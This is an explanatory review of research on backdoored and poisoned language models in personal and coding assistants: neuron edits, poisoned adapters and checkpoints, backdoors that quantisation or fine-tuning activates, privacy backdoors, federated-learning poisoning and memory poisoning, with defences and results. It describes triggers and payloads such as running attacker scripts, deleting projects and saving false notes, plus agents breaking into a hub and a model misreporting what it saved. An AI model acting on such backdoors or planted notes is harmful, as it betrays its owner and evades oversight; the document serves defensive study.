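### Why benchmarks miss it, and why a short command is enough

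Benchmarks miss Lazarus partly for the same reason that they miss other backdoors, which is that their questions almost never contain the trigger. In addition, the original neurons were contributing next to nothing, so the model loses almost nothing when an attacker overwrites them. Zeng and colleagues measured the change on ordinary sessions with the KL divergence, which compares the clean model's next-token probabilities p with the edited model's probabilities q:

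KL = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the result is zero if the two models agree completely. The averages were between 0.002 and 0.018.

Two edited versions of Qwen kept most of their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, The Hacker News reports a fall from 46.59% to 42.05%. These percentages match 41 and 37 tasks solved out of 88, so the fall may amount to four tasks. A fall that small could be chance, although both edited versions showed it. Either way, someone who downloads a modified model would not be surprised by a score a few points away from the original's.

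A handful of neurons can produce only a handful of tokens. This would seriously limit an attack on a chatbot, but an agent with command-line access can run a short command that downloads a longer program of the attacker's choosing. That program has all the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenClaw, the assistant software introduced earlier, gives the agent command-line access, a network connection and its user's credentials by default. A triggered model would give the attacker roughly the access of someone logged in remotely as the laptop's owner, including her client files and mailbox.

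In one demonstration, the researchers asked an agent running a backdoored Nemotron model, this time with ten edited neurons, to repair a faulty web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a connection error, which was the trigger, and the model wrote a command that downloaded and ran a script. In this test, the script only printed a banner. The user had typed nothing unusual, and connection errors are common in this kind of work.

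*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique when it published the research. An attacker first needs to change the stored weights, which insiders, hub uploaders and people with stolen developer accounts can do. Zeng and colleagues also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during internal security tests. They do not report that the agents altered any models, but an intruder with enough access to a hub could replace a file that an honest developer had uploaded.

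The edits leave traces in the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can find them, though the detector in the Lazarus paper also flags some clean models.

### Backdoored adapters

Instead of editing neurons, attackers can train an adapter on poisoned examples and publish it. Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of user-uploaded adapters, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026), which studies how easily an uploader can backdoor one. The adapters in the study turn a small model into a filter that labels each incoming message as prompt injection or benign. The owner of the laptop could sensibly install such a filter for her mail, but a backdoored one would let through any attack that included the trigger.

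Lelle started with 546 clean training examples and a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights. The trigger was a citation of one internet standard (an RFC). Each poisoned example was a prompt injection with the citation in front, labeled "benign". The backdoor did not work with ten or fewer poisoned examples, but with 25 it worked every time in the first test. Lelle then trained three adapters at each of ten counts between 10 and 25, using different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

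| Poisoned examples | Average attack success rate | Standard deviation over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 19 | 56.1% | 5.5 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

The backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, equal to 4.2% of the clean set. Just below that number, the outcome depended heavily on the seed. Lelle thinks this is because some injections are more effective as poison than others. That may be right, but the seed also determined the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training examples, so those could also explain the variation.

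Clean accuracy did not reveal the poisoning. The clean adapter scored 95.7% and the one trained with 50 poisoned examples scored 94.8%, a difference of one message in a test set of 116.

Larger models learned the backdoor from fewer examples. In a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and was fully reliable by 15. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 16 and 32 always produced the payload, while those of rank 8 did so 52.8% of the time. All three ranks learned the legitimate task about equally well, so a lower-rank adapter gives some protection without an obvious loss of performance, at least in this test, but it would not stop an attacker who added more poisoned examples.

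Lelle also tested whether other phrases would activate the backdoor. In the adapter with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 96% of the time, though the training data mentioned only one RFC. Citations of other technical authorities, in the same format, worked 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%. The model had apparently learned to respond to "RFC" and ignore most of the rest of the phrase. The response broadened only as the backdoor grew strong. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact trigger worked 53% of the time and other RFC citations 26%.

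It is hard to predict which part of a trigger a model will learn to respond to. A small Llama model trained on the same poison responded to the word "per" at the start of the citation, and almost any phrase beginning with lowercase "per" set off the backdoor. With a different trigger, made of common English words, the Qwen model learned a combination of several words, and none of the other kinds of phrase set off the backdoor. Someone testing a suspicious adapter would therefore have to guess a phrase fairly close to the trigger without knowing which part of it matters.

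Accidental activation would not help the owner much in noticing this backdoor. If an innocent message triggered it, the filter would correctly label the message "benign". She would see a mistake only when an actual attack got through.

### Poisoned models for coding agents

A model can label a message with one word, but an agent has to choose among tools and write a valid command, often after many other steps. Training a backdoor into an agent's work seems to take much more poison. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in November that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, a research paper from the same month, in which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) poisoned two Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion weights, both small enough for a personal computer.

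They began with about 2,400 recorded sessions in which an agent had solved a programming task. They then added 600 or 1,200 poisoned sessions, along with a matching clean session for each, so that poisoned sessions made up 17% or 25% of the training set. The trigger was a string in a file or other material that the agent read while working. One payload deleted the user's project, another leaked the commands the user typed, and the third opened the user's computer to remote access.

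The attack succeeded 86% to 100% of the time on tasks like those in training. Five public software projects that the models had not trained on provided a better test. Average success rates there ranged from 33% to 63% with the smaller amount of poison and from 84% to 95% with the larger. One of the payloads never worked in these projects when the researchers used 240 or fewer poisoned sessions. False activations were rare, occurring in only one of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison level, at an average rate of 5%.

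These numbers are far above the 23 examples in Lelle's study. The difference hardly matters to someone who publishes a finished checkpoint, or an entire dataset for others to train on, because they choose all the training data. A contributor to a shared dataset would find it much harder to supply a sixth of the total.

The poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary programming, which a buyer might notice. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, fell from 42.9% to 38.1%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 40.9%. After that training, the same model scored 35.6% on a second benchmark, TerminalBench-Lite, above the clean model's 31.0%. The backdoor survived the training, with a success rate of 96.2%.

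Syros and colleagues conclude that the extra training recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model but generous for the larger one, whose SWE-bench score fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and was 47.3% after the extra training. The larger model often ran out of time, and excluding those runs, it scored within 1.3 points of the clean one. The improvement on TerminalBench-Lite probably reflects the additional training, which the clean models did not receive, but a user comparing scores on a hub sees only that the backdoored model did better.

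The backdoor did show up in the reasoning that the models write before they act, where the researchers had trained them to mention the trigger. When the researchers removed those passages from the poisoned examples, the attack's success rate in the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. An owner who keeps and checks her agent's reasoning could therefore catch this version of the attack. She might miss other versions, since Syros and colleagues cite work in which backdoored models wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

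The choice of agent software also made a large difference. The researchers had recorded the poisoned sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where one payload had success rates of 97% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. The rates were 74% and 77% in Pi, an open-source alternative, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could also deliberately restrict a backdoor to one program. It then worked in 63% and 95% of triggered trials in that program and in none elsewhere. A hub that tested such a model in a different program would miss the backdoor, even if it used the right trigger. The most informative test uses the owner's own software and the exact file she runs, because some backdoors appear only after quantisation.

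## Corruption during local adaptation

The model on the owner's laptop probably differs from every file that anyone else has tested. She may have quantised it, merged an adapter into it and trained it on her own mail. Strangers can influence some of these steps through the text they send. Other steps give an attacker no new access but can activate something the attacker built into the model before publishing it.

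### How assistants adapt in 2026

Quantisation is the best-documented form of local adaptation. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 70,000 models on Hugging Face quantised with one popular family of methods, and more than 100 million downloads of them. A volunteer often converts somebody else's model and uploads the result, so the user never handles the full-precision version.

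Hugging Face hosts millions of fine-tuned models, according to *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025). Many specialise in a subject such as medicine or mathematics, but the same tools can train an adapter on one person's mail.

The ready-made assistants described earlier are designed more cautiously. Apple says it does not train on customers' data, and OpenClaw normally just saves notes. Chatbot providers do learn from their users, but they update one shared model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) explain in *LLM Hypnosis* that providers collect ordinary users' votes on answers and periodically retrain on them. An assistant on a laptop could do the same for one person by using her votes and corrections as rewards for reinforcement learning.

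Federated learning falls between these two arrangements. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the weights to a server, which averages the changes into a shared model.

### Strangers' mail as training data

Suppose the laptop assistant retrains its adapter every week on pairs of incoming emails and replies. A stranger who wants the model to describe a supplier's invoices as already approved needs that claim to appear in the replies, but can write only the emails. The owner is unlikely to make the claim, so training on pairs gives her some protection as long as she writes the replies herself.

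If the assistant drafts the owner's replies, a stranger can influence both the email and the reply in a training pair. An email containing a prompt injection might get a false sentence into the draft. If the owner sends the draft without noticing, the assistant will save the pair as an example of a good reply, and the next round of training will make the sentence more likely. Training on whole documents is a more direct risk, because the model learns to reproduce every word of a brochure or contract that somebody else wrote.

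*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that several popular fine-tuning programs train the model by default to predict the prompt as well as the answer. With this default, the model also learns to predict a stranger's email in the prompt. But it learns the email as something a correspondent would write, so the effect on its own replies may be small.

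The fine-tuning experiments described earlier suggest that about 50 poisoned pairs could be enough, or 1% of a mailbox with 5,000 pairs. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that poisoning 1% of the fine-tuning data was enough, even when the trigger was an emotional tone with no fixed wording. In all these experiments, though, the attacker supplied finished training examples. An attacker who can only send mail has to get past the spam filter and then rely on the owner or her assistant to complete each example.

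### One user's votes

Votes seem safer than mail as training data because a voter cannot write the answer. Hillel and colleagues tested whether this limit protects a model. Their attacker is an ordinary user of a shared chatbot who can only send prompts and vote answers up or down.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one when it appears. Models follow this request fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights gave it 47% of the time. The random choice is important because of what preference training does with a vote. For an answer y to a prompt x, it works on the quantity

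r = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π is the probability that the model now gives to the answer and π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training. An upvote pushes r up and a downvote pushes it down. If the model never wrote the false statement, the attacker would have nothing to vote for. If the model always wrote it, the probability would already be close to one and could hardly rise.

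The researchers simulated the votes and did not attack a live service. They trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. One false claim described an invented animal called a "wag". Asked to choose between this description and a statement that no such animal exists, the model chose the description 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards. This rose to 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question "What is a wag?"

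Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the first version of the attack may only have made the model unsure. The results are more convincing for false financial news, where the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack and about 81% afterwards. As in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. A hundred poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced a rate of 73%.

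When asked open questions after training on the same 2,000 pieces of feedback, the model went back to its original answers about wags and the stock market. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 votes, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. By contrast, after the attacker voted for programs that skip a standard security check when they connect to a website, the model left out the check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it has already learned than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned.

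The training method also made a large difference. In the main experiments, which used KTO, a method that learns from single votes, the model chose the false description of the wag 51% of the time. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it chose the false description 11% of the time and repeated it in 5% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues nonetheless call the effects of the two methods comparable.

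The study shows that one persistent user could change a shared model for everyone if the provider trained on raw votes with a method like KTO. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so the provider might not notice the attack. A provider could make the attack harder by limiting how many votes count from one account, or by discarding votes on prompts that dictate the answer. The researchers could not test what safeguards commercial services have.

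Only the owner of a personal assistant votes, which seems to exclude this attacker. The protection is weaker if the assistant counts every draft she sends unchanged as an upvote, because she then upvotes any sentence a stranger has slipped into the draft.

### Backdoors that quantisation activates

Some tampered models behave well in every test of the published file and misbehave only after the owner has quantised them. Quantisation rounds many different weights to the same value. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can start with a model that misbehaves and adjust its weights, without changing the values they round to, until the full-precision version behaves well. Quantisation removes these adjustments, and the misbehaviour returns.

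*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) demonstrated this on image classifiers, with backdoors that worked on 0.4% to 22% of triggered images before quantisation and on 94% to 100% afterwards. The most common quantisation methods for language models are more complicated because they use a separate scale for each small block of weights. This prevents an attacker from calculating the margins exactly, but Egashira and colleagues found that estimates are good enough. They tampered with an 8-billion-weight Llama model and converted it to a popular 4-bit version of the GGUF format.

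| Measure | Clean model, full precision | Tampered model, full precision | Tampered model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a fast-food brand | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests that the model refuses | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
| Programs free of detected security flaws | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |

The researchers trained a separate model for each of the three behaviours. In the last row, the tampered model looks safer than the clean one until somebody quantises it, so a careful user who compared the published files might well choose it. The attacker does not need to quantise the model or persuade anyone to, because volunteers routinely quantise popular models.

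An attacker needs some idea of how users will quantise the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between insiders, who may know which method an organisation uses, and outsiders, who can only aim at the common defaults. A more recent study, *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), suggests that outsiders can aim at many defaults at once. The team trained models to misbehave after any of 13 conversions. Besides quantisation, these included pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, and merging with another complete model. They tested three kinds of misbehaviour in four models after each conversion, and the misbehaviour appeared in at least 20% of answers in 137 of the 156 combinations. Before conversion, the rate never exceeded 6% in the two models the paper reports in most detail.

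One of the three kinds needs both a conversion and a trigger phrase. The Llama model answered in English until the researchers converted it to 4-bit GGUF. It then answered in Chinese 78% of the time when the prompt contained the phrase, and never without it.

Small choices during conversion greatly changed the results. The quantisation method GPTQ uses a sample of ordinary text to decide how to round the model's weights. For a Llama model with a planted brand name, the brand appeared in 16% of answers with one sample and in 82% to 95% with three others. At 8 bits it appeared in 3%. A clean result for one quantised version is therefore weak evidence that another version of the same model is clean, even if both use 4 bits.

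Attackers can also leave the base model alone and supply a malicious adapter. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that such an adapter can behave normally on a trusted base model until the owner quantises the base. They recommend testing adapters on the quantised version. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes how a compromised quantisation tool could plant a backdoor in a clean model through the way it rounds the weights.

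Adding small random noise to the weights before rounding is a partial defence, because it disturbs the attacker's precise adjustments. In tests by Egashira and colleagues, noise made the quantised models' code as secure as that of the clean originals. But the best amount was ten times larger for a Qwen model than for Llama, and too much noise made the models worse at other tasks. An owner would have to find the right amount by trial and error, as the researchers did.

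### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Fine-tuning can also activate a behaviour that an attacker has hidden in a model, even if the owner's data is clean. To prepare the model, the attacker repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy, measures whether the copy misbehaves, and adjusts the original so that later fine-tuned copies will misbehave more. The attacker also trains the original to keep answering normally.

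Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on models of up to 3 billion weights. In one experiment, they planted a brand name in Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft. The name appeared in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. It appeared in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems, 43.8% after medical questions, and 47.2% after programming tasks. Fine-tuning on general instructions with ordinary answers raised the rate to only 0.6%, probably because those examples taught the model to answer without the brand.

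These experiments changed all the model's weights. Laptop owners are more likely to train an adapter, and the results for adapters are much less alarming. The researchers compared the two methods on a Llama model with 1 billion weights, repeating each test five times.

| Owner's training data | Brand appears after full fine-tuning | Brand appears after training an adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 43.6% | 8.8% |
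| Mathematics | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| Programming | 12.7% | 0.2% |

Gloaguen and colleagues describe the attack as robust to adapters, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The attack was also sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Rates above or below the one used in the main experiments reduced the brand's appearances to below 5%. An attacker who publishes a popular model may not mind, since some people who download it will happen to use settings under which the attack works.

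The researchers also planted a weakness in safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training too, so the tampered model must be compared with a clean one. Before fine-tuning, a clean Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 4% of harmful requests and the tampered one with 3%, so the published models looked alike. After fine-tuning, the clean model complied with between 11% and 43%, depending on the data, and the tampered one with 56% to 95%.

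The planted behaviours appeared within a few hundred training steps, so the researchers advise owners to test the model after fine-tuning. This works for behaviours that show up in ordinary answers, but it would probably miss one that also needs a trigger.

### Base models that collect private data

A tampered base model can do harm without ever giving a wrong answer, by memorising the private data that its new owner uses for fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr demonstrated an early form of this in 2024. In *Privacy Backdoors*, they used the fact that each training step leaves a trace of the example in the weights. When an example activates a neuron, the weights leading into that neuron change by

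Δw = −η g x

where x is the list of numbers that represents the example, g measures how the error depends on the neuron's response, and η is the learning rate. The change is a scaled copy of the example. Normally thousands of later changes blur it beyond recognition. Feng and Tramèr built neurons that respond to one example and then shut down, so the copy survives until the end of training. They recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers, mostly by reading the fine-tuned weights. They tested only full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the method would work with an adapter.

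A weaker attack reveals only whether a person's data was in the training set. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, found that tampering with the base model made this much easier to determine. That could matter if, for example, a model was trained only on one clinic's patient records.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover whole prompts from fine-tuning data without seeing the fine-tuned model's weights. The publisher of the base model trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating prompts from its training data. After someone else fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat prompts from that person's data. The researchers fine-tuned models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 prompts and recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts word for word. When they knew which words the prompts began with, the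 best result was 94.9%. They recovered more of the data from larger models.

For the laptop assistant, the prompts are the emails that clients have sent. The attack relies on the default setting, which trains the model to predict prompts as well as replies, so an owner who trains only on the replies should avoid this version of it. The attacker must also be able to send the secret instruction to the fine-tuned model and see the response. This is possible even on a private laptop if the assistant answers mail automatically, because it will answer the attacker's mail too. Recovering a whole mailbox this way would be conspicuous because it would take so many messages. The researchers collected 2,000 responses for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words. A few messages might expose one client's email, though the attacker could not easily choose which.

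Zhang and colleagues found no satisfactory defence. Asking a model in plain language to repeat its training prompts revealed the tampering in one version, but not in another whose secret instruction was a nonsense phrase. Longer fine-tuning made the leak of training data worse. Differential privacy, which limits each example's influence on the weights, reduced the leak but made the model considerably less useful.

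The code that comes with some models is a further risk. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that such code can make a model memorise passwords and similar secrets while its owner fine-tunes it offline.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, an attacker can join as an ordinary participant. Zhan and colleagues credit Bagdasaryan and colleagues with demonstrating in 2020 that a participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model. The weakness comes from the averaging. In each round the server calculates

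w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

where w is a weight in the shared model and Δᵢ is the change that device i proposes.

Suppose ten phones take part, and nine of them send a change that would raise a certain weight by 0.1. The tenth belongs to an attacker who wants to lower the weight by 1. If the attacker sends −1, the average is (0.9 − 1) / 10 = −0.01, and the weight barely changes. If the attacker sends −10.9, the average is (0.9 − 10.9) / 10 = −1, as intended. The same arithmetic works for every weight at once, so a single phone can determine the outcome of the round. The attacker has to guess what the other phones will send, but a rough guess is enough once the model is nearly trained, because their changes are then small.

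A server that sees each proposal can easily counter this by rejecting −10.9 or by capping every proposal at a limit such as 0.2 in either direction. With that cap, the average would be (0.9 − 0.2) / 10 = 0.07, and the attacker would need many more phones or rounds.

However, letting the server see each proposal weakens the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide. As the formula for Δw shows, a change in the weights can contain a copy of a training example. Feng and Tramèr note that a malicious server can exploit this by altering the model it sends out, so that the phones' proposals reveal their users' data.

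Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual proposals. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, which one phone adds to its proposal and the other subtracts. If an honest phone and the attacker's phone agree on 52, the honest phone sends 0.1 + 52 = 52.1 and the attacker's phone sends −10.9 − 52 = −62.9. These two messages add up to −10.8, the same as the original proposals. In practice, the random numbers come from a range so large that each message looks random by itself, and the server learns only the total.

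The server in the example therefore receives only the sum of the ten proposals, −10. It cannot distinguish nine phones proposing 0.1 and one proposing −10.9 from all ten proposing −1. It could limit the total, but this would also restrict honest changes. It could instead require each phone to attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden proposal is within the limit. That would stop a single phone from dominating a round, but an attacker could still send small poisoned changes over many rounds, and the server could not inspect them.

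## Corrupted memory in assistants that do not retrain

Many personal assistants adapt only by writing notes and reading them back later. If a stranger's false claim gets into those notes, it can influence the assistant for months, even though the model's weights do not change.

### How a note becomes an action

The assistant reads an email and saves a note to a file or database about something that seems worth keeping. When a later request brings the note back into the model's input, the model acts on it and may write another note.

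Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, explain that OpenClaw loads a few files, including its main memory file, into every session. It looks up other notes only when they seem relevant. A database of notes usually measures relevance by turning the request and each note into lists of numbers, q and m, and calculating

similarity = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

The similarity score is close to 1 when the two texts concern the same subject. The software passes the highest-scoring notes to the model, regardless of who wrote them. A false note about one supplier therefore stays out of the model's input until the owner asks about that supplier, much as a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears.

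*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how corrupted memory could cost a business money. On 30 May an assistant reads a supplier's document with a payment instruction valid until 30 June. It saves the account details but leaves out the expiry date. On 13 July it uses the saved details to pay an invoice into an obsolete account. In this example an attacker planted the instruction, but a careless summary of an honest document could lead to the same mistake.

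### A false note compared with a poisoned training example

Corrupted memory, like corrupted training data, can change an assistant's behaviour long after the message that delivered it has gone. A prompt injection normally ends with the conversation, but a security analyst quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) warns that a planted fact "may be recalled and acted on weeks later". Deng, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) by planting an invented policy in the assistant's memory. In later sessions, the assistant cited the policy and refused a harmless request.

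A note in memory can change an assistant's behaviour because the model receives it alongside the owner's instructions, with nothing to distinguish the two. In *ZoneClaw*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a plausible writing rule into OpenClaw's memory and gave the assistant 30 office tasks. It followed the rule in 14 tasks. That fell to four when another note discouraged unrequested additions, and to zero when the user's request contradicted the rule. An owner can therefore override a false note, but only if she anticipates the behaviour it will cause.

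Corrupted memory is easier to inspect and repair than poisoned weights. A user can open a memory file, read the false sentence and delete it without retraining anything, while nobody can read a planted claim in billions of numbers. The user's software can also record which email led to which note, whereas training mixes the effects of thousands of examples in the same weights.

These advantages help only if somebody uses them. Zhang and colleagues assume that most users never inspect the memory, which keeps growing and may sit in a database that people cannot easily read.

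### One email

A stranger cannot write to the assistant's memory directly, so an attacker has to send a message that leads the assistant to save the claim the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues built an attack called MEMGHOST and a benchmark called WhisperBench to measure how often this works. Each of the benchmark's 108 cases has an inbox of ordinary emails with one from the attacker, a false fact or preference for the assistant to save, and a question the user asks in a later session. The possible harms include financial loss, bad health advice and weakened computer security. The researchers developed the attack on 52 cases and tested it on the other 56.

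An attack counted as a full success only if it met three conditions:

- The assistant saved the false claim as something it could use again.
- Its visible reply gave the user no sign that this had happened.
- Its behaviour in the later session reflected the claim.

The attack fully succeeded more often when the assistant checked the mail in the background, on a schedule, than when the user asked it to go through the inbox. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, it fully succeeded in 87.5% of background cases and 75.0% of requested ones. The rates were 71.4% and 48.2% on an assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, a toolkit for making agents. Background work suits the attacker because the software often shows the user no reply.

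A real attacker would probably succeed less often. From 200 candidate cases, the researchers kept only those in which the false claim changed OpenClaw's behaviour after they placed it in memory themselves. They also put each email straight into the inbox, past any spam filter. Simple handwritten messages never succeeded on either of these two models. But the prepared emails also worked on assistants they were not designed for, with background success rates of 80.4% on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, both running GPT-5.4.

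### Memory systems that select what to keep

Some assistants use separate memory software, such as Mem0, which extracts the important facts from a conversation, rewrites them and discards the rest. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this process defeats cruder attacks. An earlier attack worked on 72% of triggered questions when a personal assistant stored text unaltered, but on only 2% with Mem0. The software often dropped the trigger, reworded it or stored it separately from the payload.

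The researchers then designed an attack for selective systems. They planted one note among 2,000 ordinary ones and asked questions containing the trigger. The attack on the personal assistant succeeded 83% to 95% of the time, depending on which of three memory systems the assistant used. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by at most four percentage points.

The attack's success rate varied widely with the model that chose what to save. In a test on Hermes, where one model both writes the notes and answers from them, the attack succeeded 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which usually did not save the poisoned note. When separate software wrote the notes and Opus only answered from them, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. The set-ups differed in other ways too, but a cautious model may protect an owner more when it writes the notes than when it only answers from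 them. The attacker in the Hermes test typed directly into the chat, as a colleague could with a shared assistant. A stranger would have to get the same text in through an email or a web page.

### Results with newer models

GPT-5.5 was still vulnerable in two other studies. In MemSecBench, Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of assistant, memory system and model. False notes persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful outcome in 50.3%. Harm occurred in an average of 53% of cases for combinations with GPT-5.5, 58% for those with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 40% for those with MiniMax-M3.

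Ma and colleagues attacked OpenClaw with no added defences and succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 275 of 360 with three other models, including GPT-5.5. Neither study used MEMGHOST's emails, so GPT-5.5 might resist those better. The experiments also do not show how models released after GPT-5.5 behave. Zhang and colleagues planned to report their findings to the developers of OpenClaw and similar programs before publication, so updates may have changed the results for those products.

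### Filters that look for suspicious text

Zhang and colleagues tested three existing defences against MEMGHOST, and none was reliable. DataSentinel, a filter that checks incoming text for injected instructions, missed 91.6% of the emails. AgentDoG, which audits the record of an assistant's actions, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude Code SDK. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, still saved the false claim in 49.1% of cases. These percentages correspond to totals of 104 to 108 cases, so the tests apparently included the 52 cases the researchers used to develop the attack, which could make the defences look worse than they are.

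A false note need not contain anything unusual for a filter to find. "This supplier's invoices are already approved" reads like any other business note. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which the developers of a memory format planted 30 false entries and tried different ways of removing them. They scored each method as

score = H(E, U) × R

where E is the share of false entries removed, U is the share of useful memory kept, H is the harmonic mean of the two, and R measures how well the false entries stay away afterwards. Doing nothing scores zero, and so does deleting everything. Detectors that examined the content scored 0.036 out of a possible 1, while records of each entry's origin worked best. An attacker can also defeat a search for unusual entries by planting many similar ones, as *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, because the false entries then become the norm.

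Making a filter stricter also makes the assistant less accurate. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested a filter that rejects notes with high perplexity. Tightening it from the loosest setting to the strictest cut their attack's success rate from 88% to 40%, but accuracy on ordinary questions also fell from 86% to 71%.

A filter can withhold useful notes even when it causes no detectable loss of accuracy. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four defences on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A model that screened new messages increased token use by 1.5% and blocked 0.4% of the messages. A model that judged each note at retrieval increased token use by 3.0% and withheld at least one note for 14.9% of questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld notes found that only two had been withheld for good reason. Neither defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, though the study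 was too small to rule out a loss of a few points.

### Showing the owner what was saved

MEMGHOST depends on the owner not noticing it, so Zhang and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the user's request, asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done.

| Assistant and model | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, report requested | False claim saved, report requested |
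|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 1.8% | 67.9% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 51.8% | 3.6% | 87.5% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 94.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% | 23.2% | 33.9% |

This simple measure worked far better than DataSentinel or AgentDoG on OpenClaw, but it mostly exposed the false notes rather than preventing them. The owner still has to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the note. The test covered only tasks the user had requested, and an assistant working in the background may not show the user anything.

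A model's report of what it has saved is not always accurate. Sonnet 4.6 saved 19 false claims, and 13 of those attacks succeeded with no sign visible to the user. Software could compile a list of changes from the memory files, which would not depend on the model's account of its own actions. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping such logs and asking the user to confirm sensitive notes.

### Recording origins and separating trust

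A memory system can store "an email from this address says the invoices are approved" instead of "the invoices are approved". *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a store that records who said what. In 42 trials, the assistant using it never presented an outsider's claim as a fact. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the trials covered only 14 different questions.

A cryptographic signature can protect the record of a note's origin from tampering, but it shows only which component wrote the note. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* warns that a hijacked plug-in with permission to write notes would put valid signatures on false ones.

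It is unclear how much checking origins reduces an assistant's everyday usefulness. Bhowmik measured no reduction for a defence that blocks everything not written by the user, but the test data did not record where each message came from. The software treated every message as the user's, so the defence never blocked anything. On a real mailbox, it would also block a client's genuine request not to receive phone calls.

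ZoneClaw avoids this loss by keeping outsiders' claims without letting them guide actions. Suppose a stranger emails the laptop's owner to say that one supplier's invoices no longer need approval. A process that cannot take any outside action reads the email and records the claim and its source in an untrusted zone. The processes that plan and carry out the owner's requests can read only a fixed policy she wrote and a zone of trusted notes. A gatekeeper process promotes a claim to the trusted zone only if the policy and the trusted notes support it. The claim about the invoices is not promoted, so it stays on file but does not affect how the assistant handles them.

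Ma and colleagues compared ZoneClaw with four other defences. In some of their attacks, the assistant secretly copied messages to an extra recipient, and in others it took information from a source the attacker preferred. These are the combined results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 120 trials for each defence.

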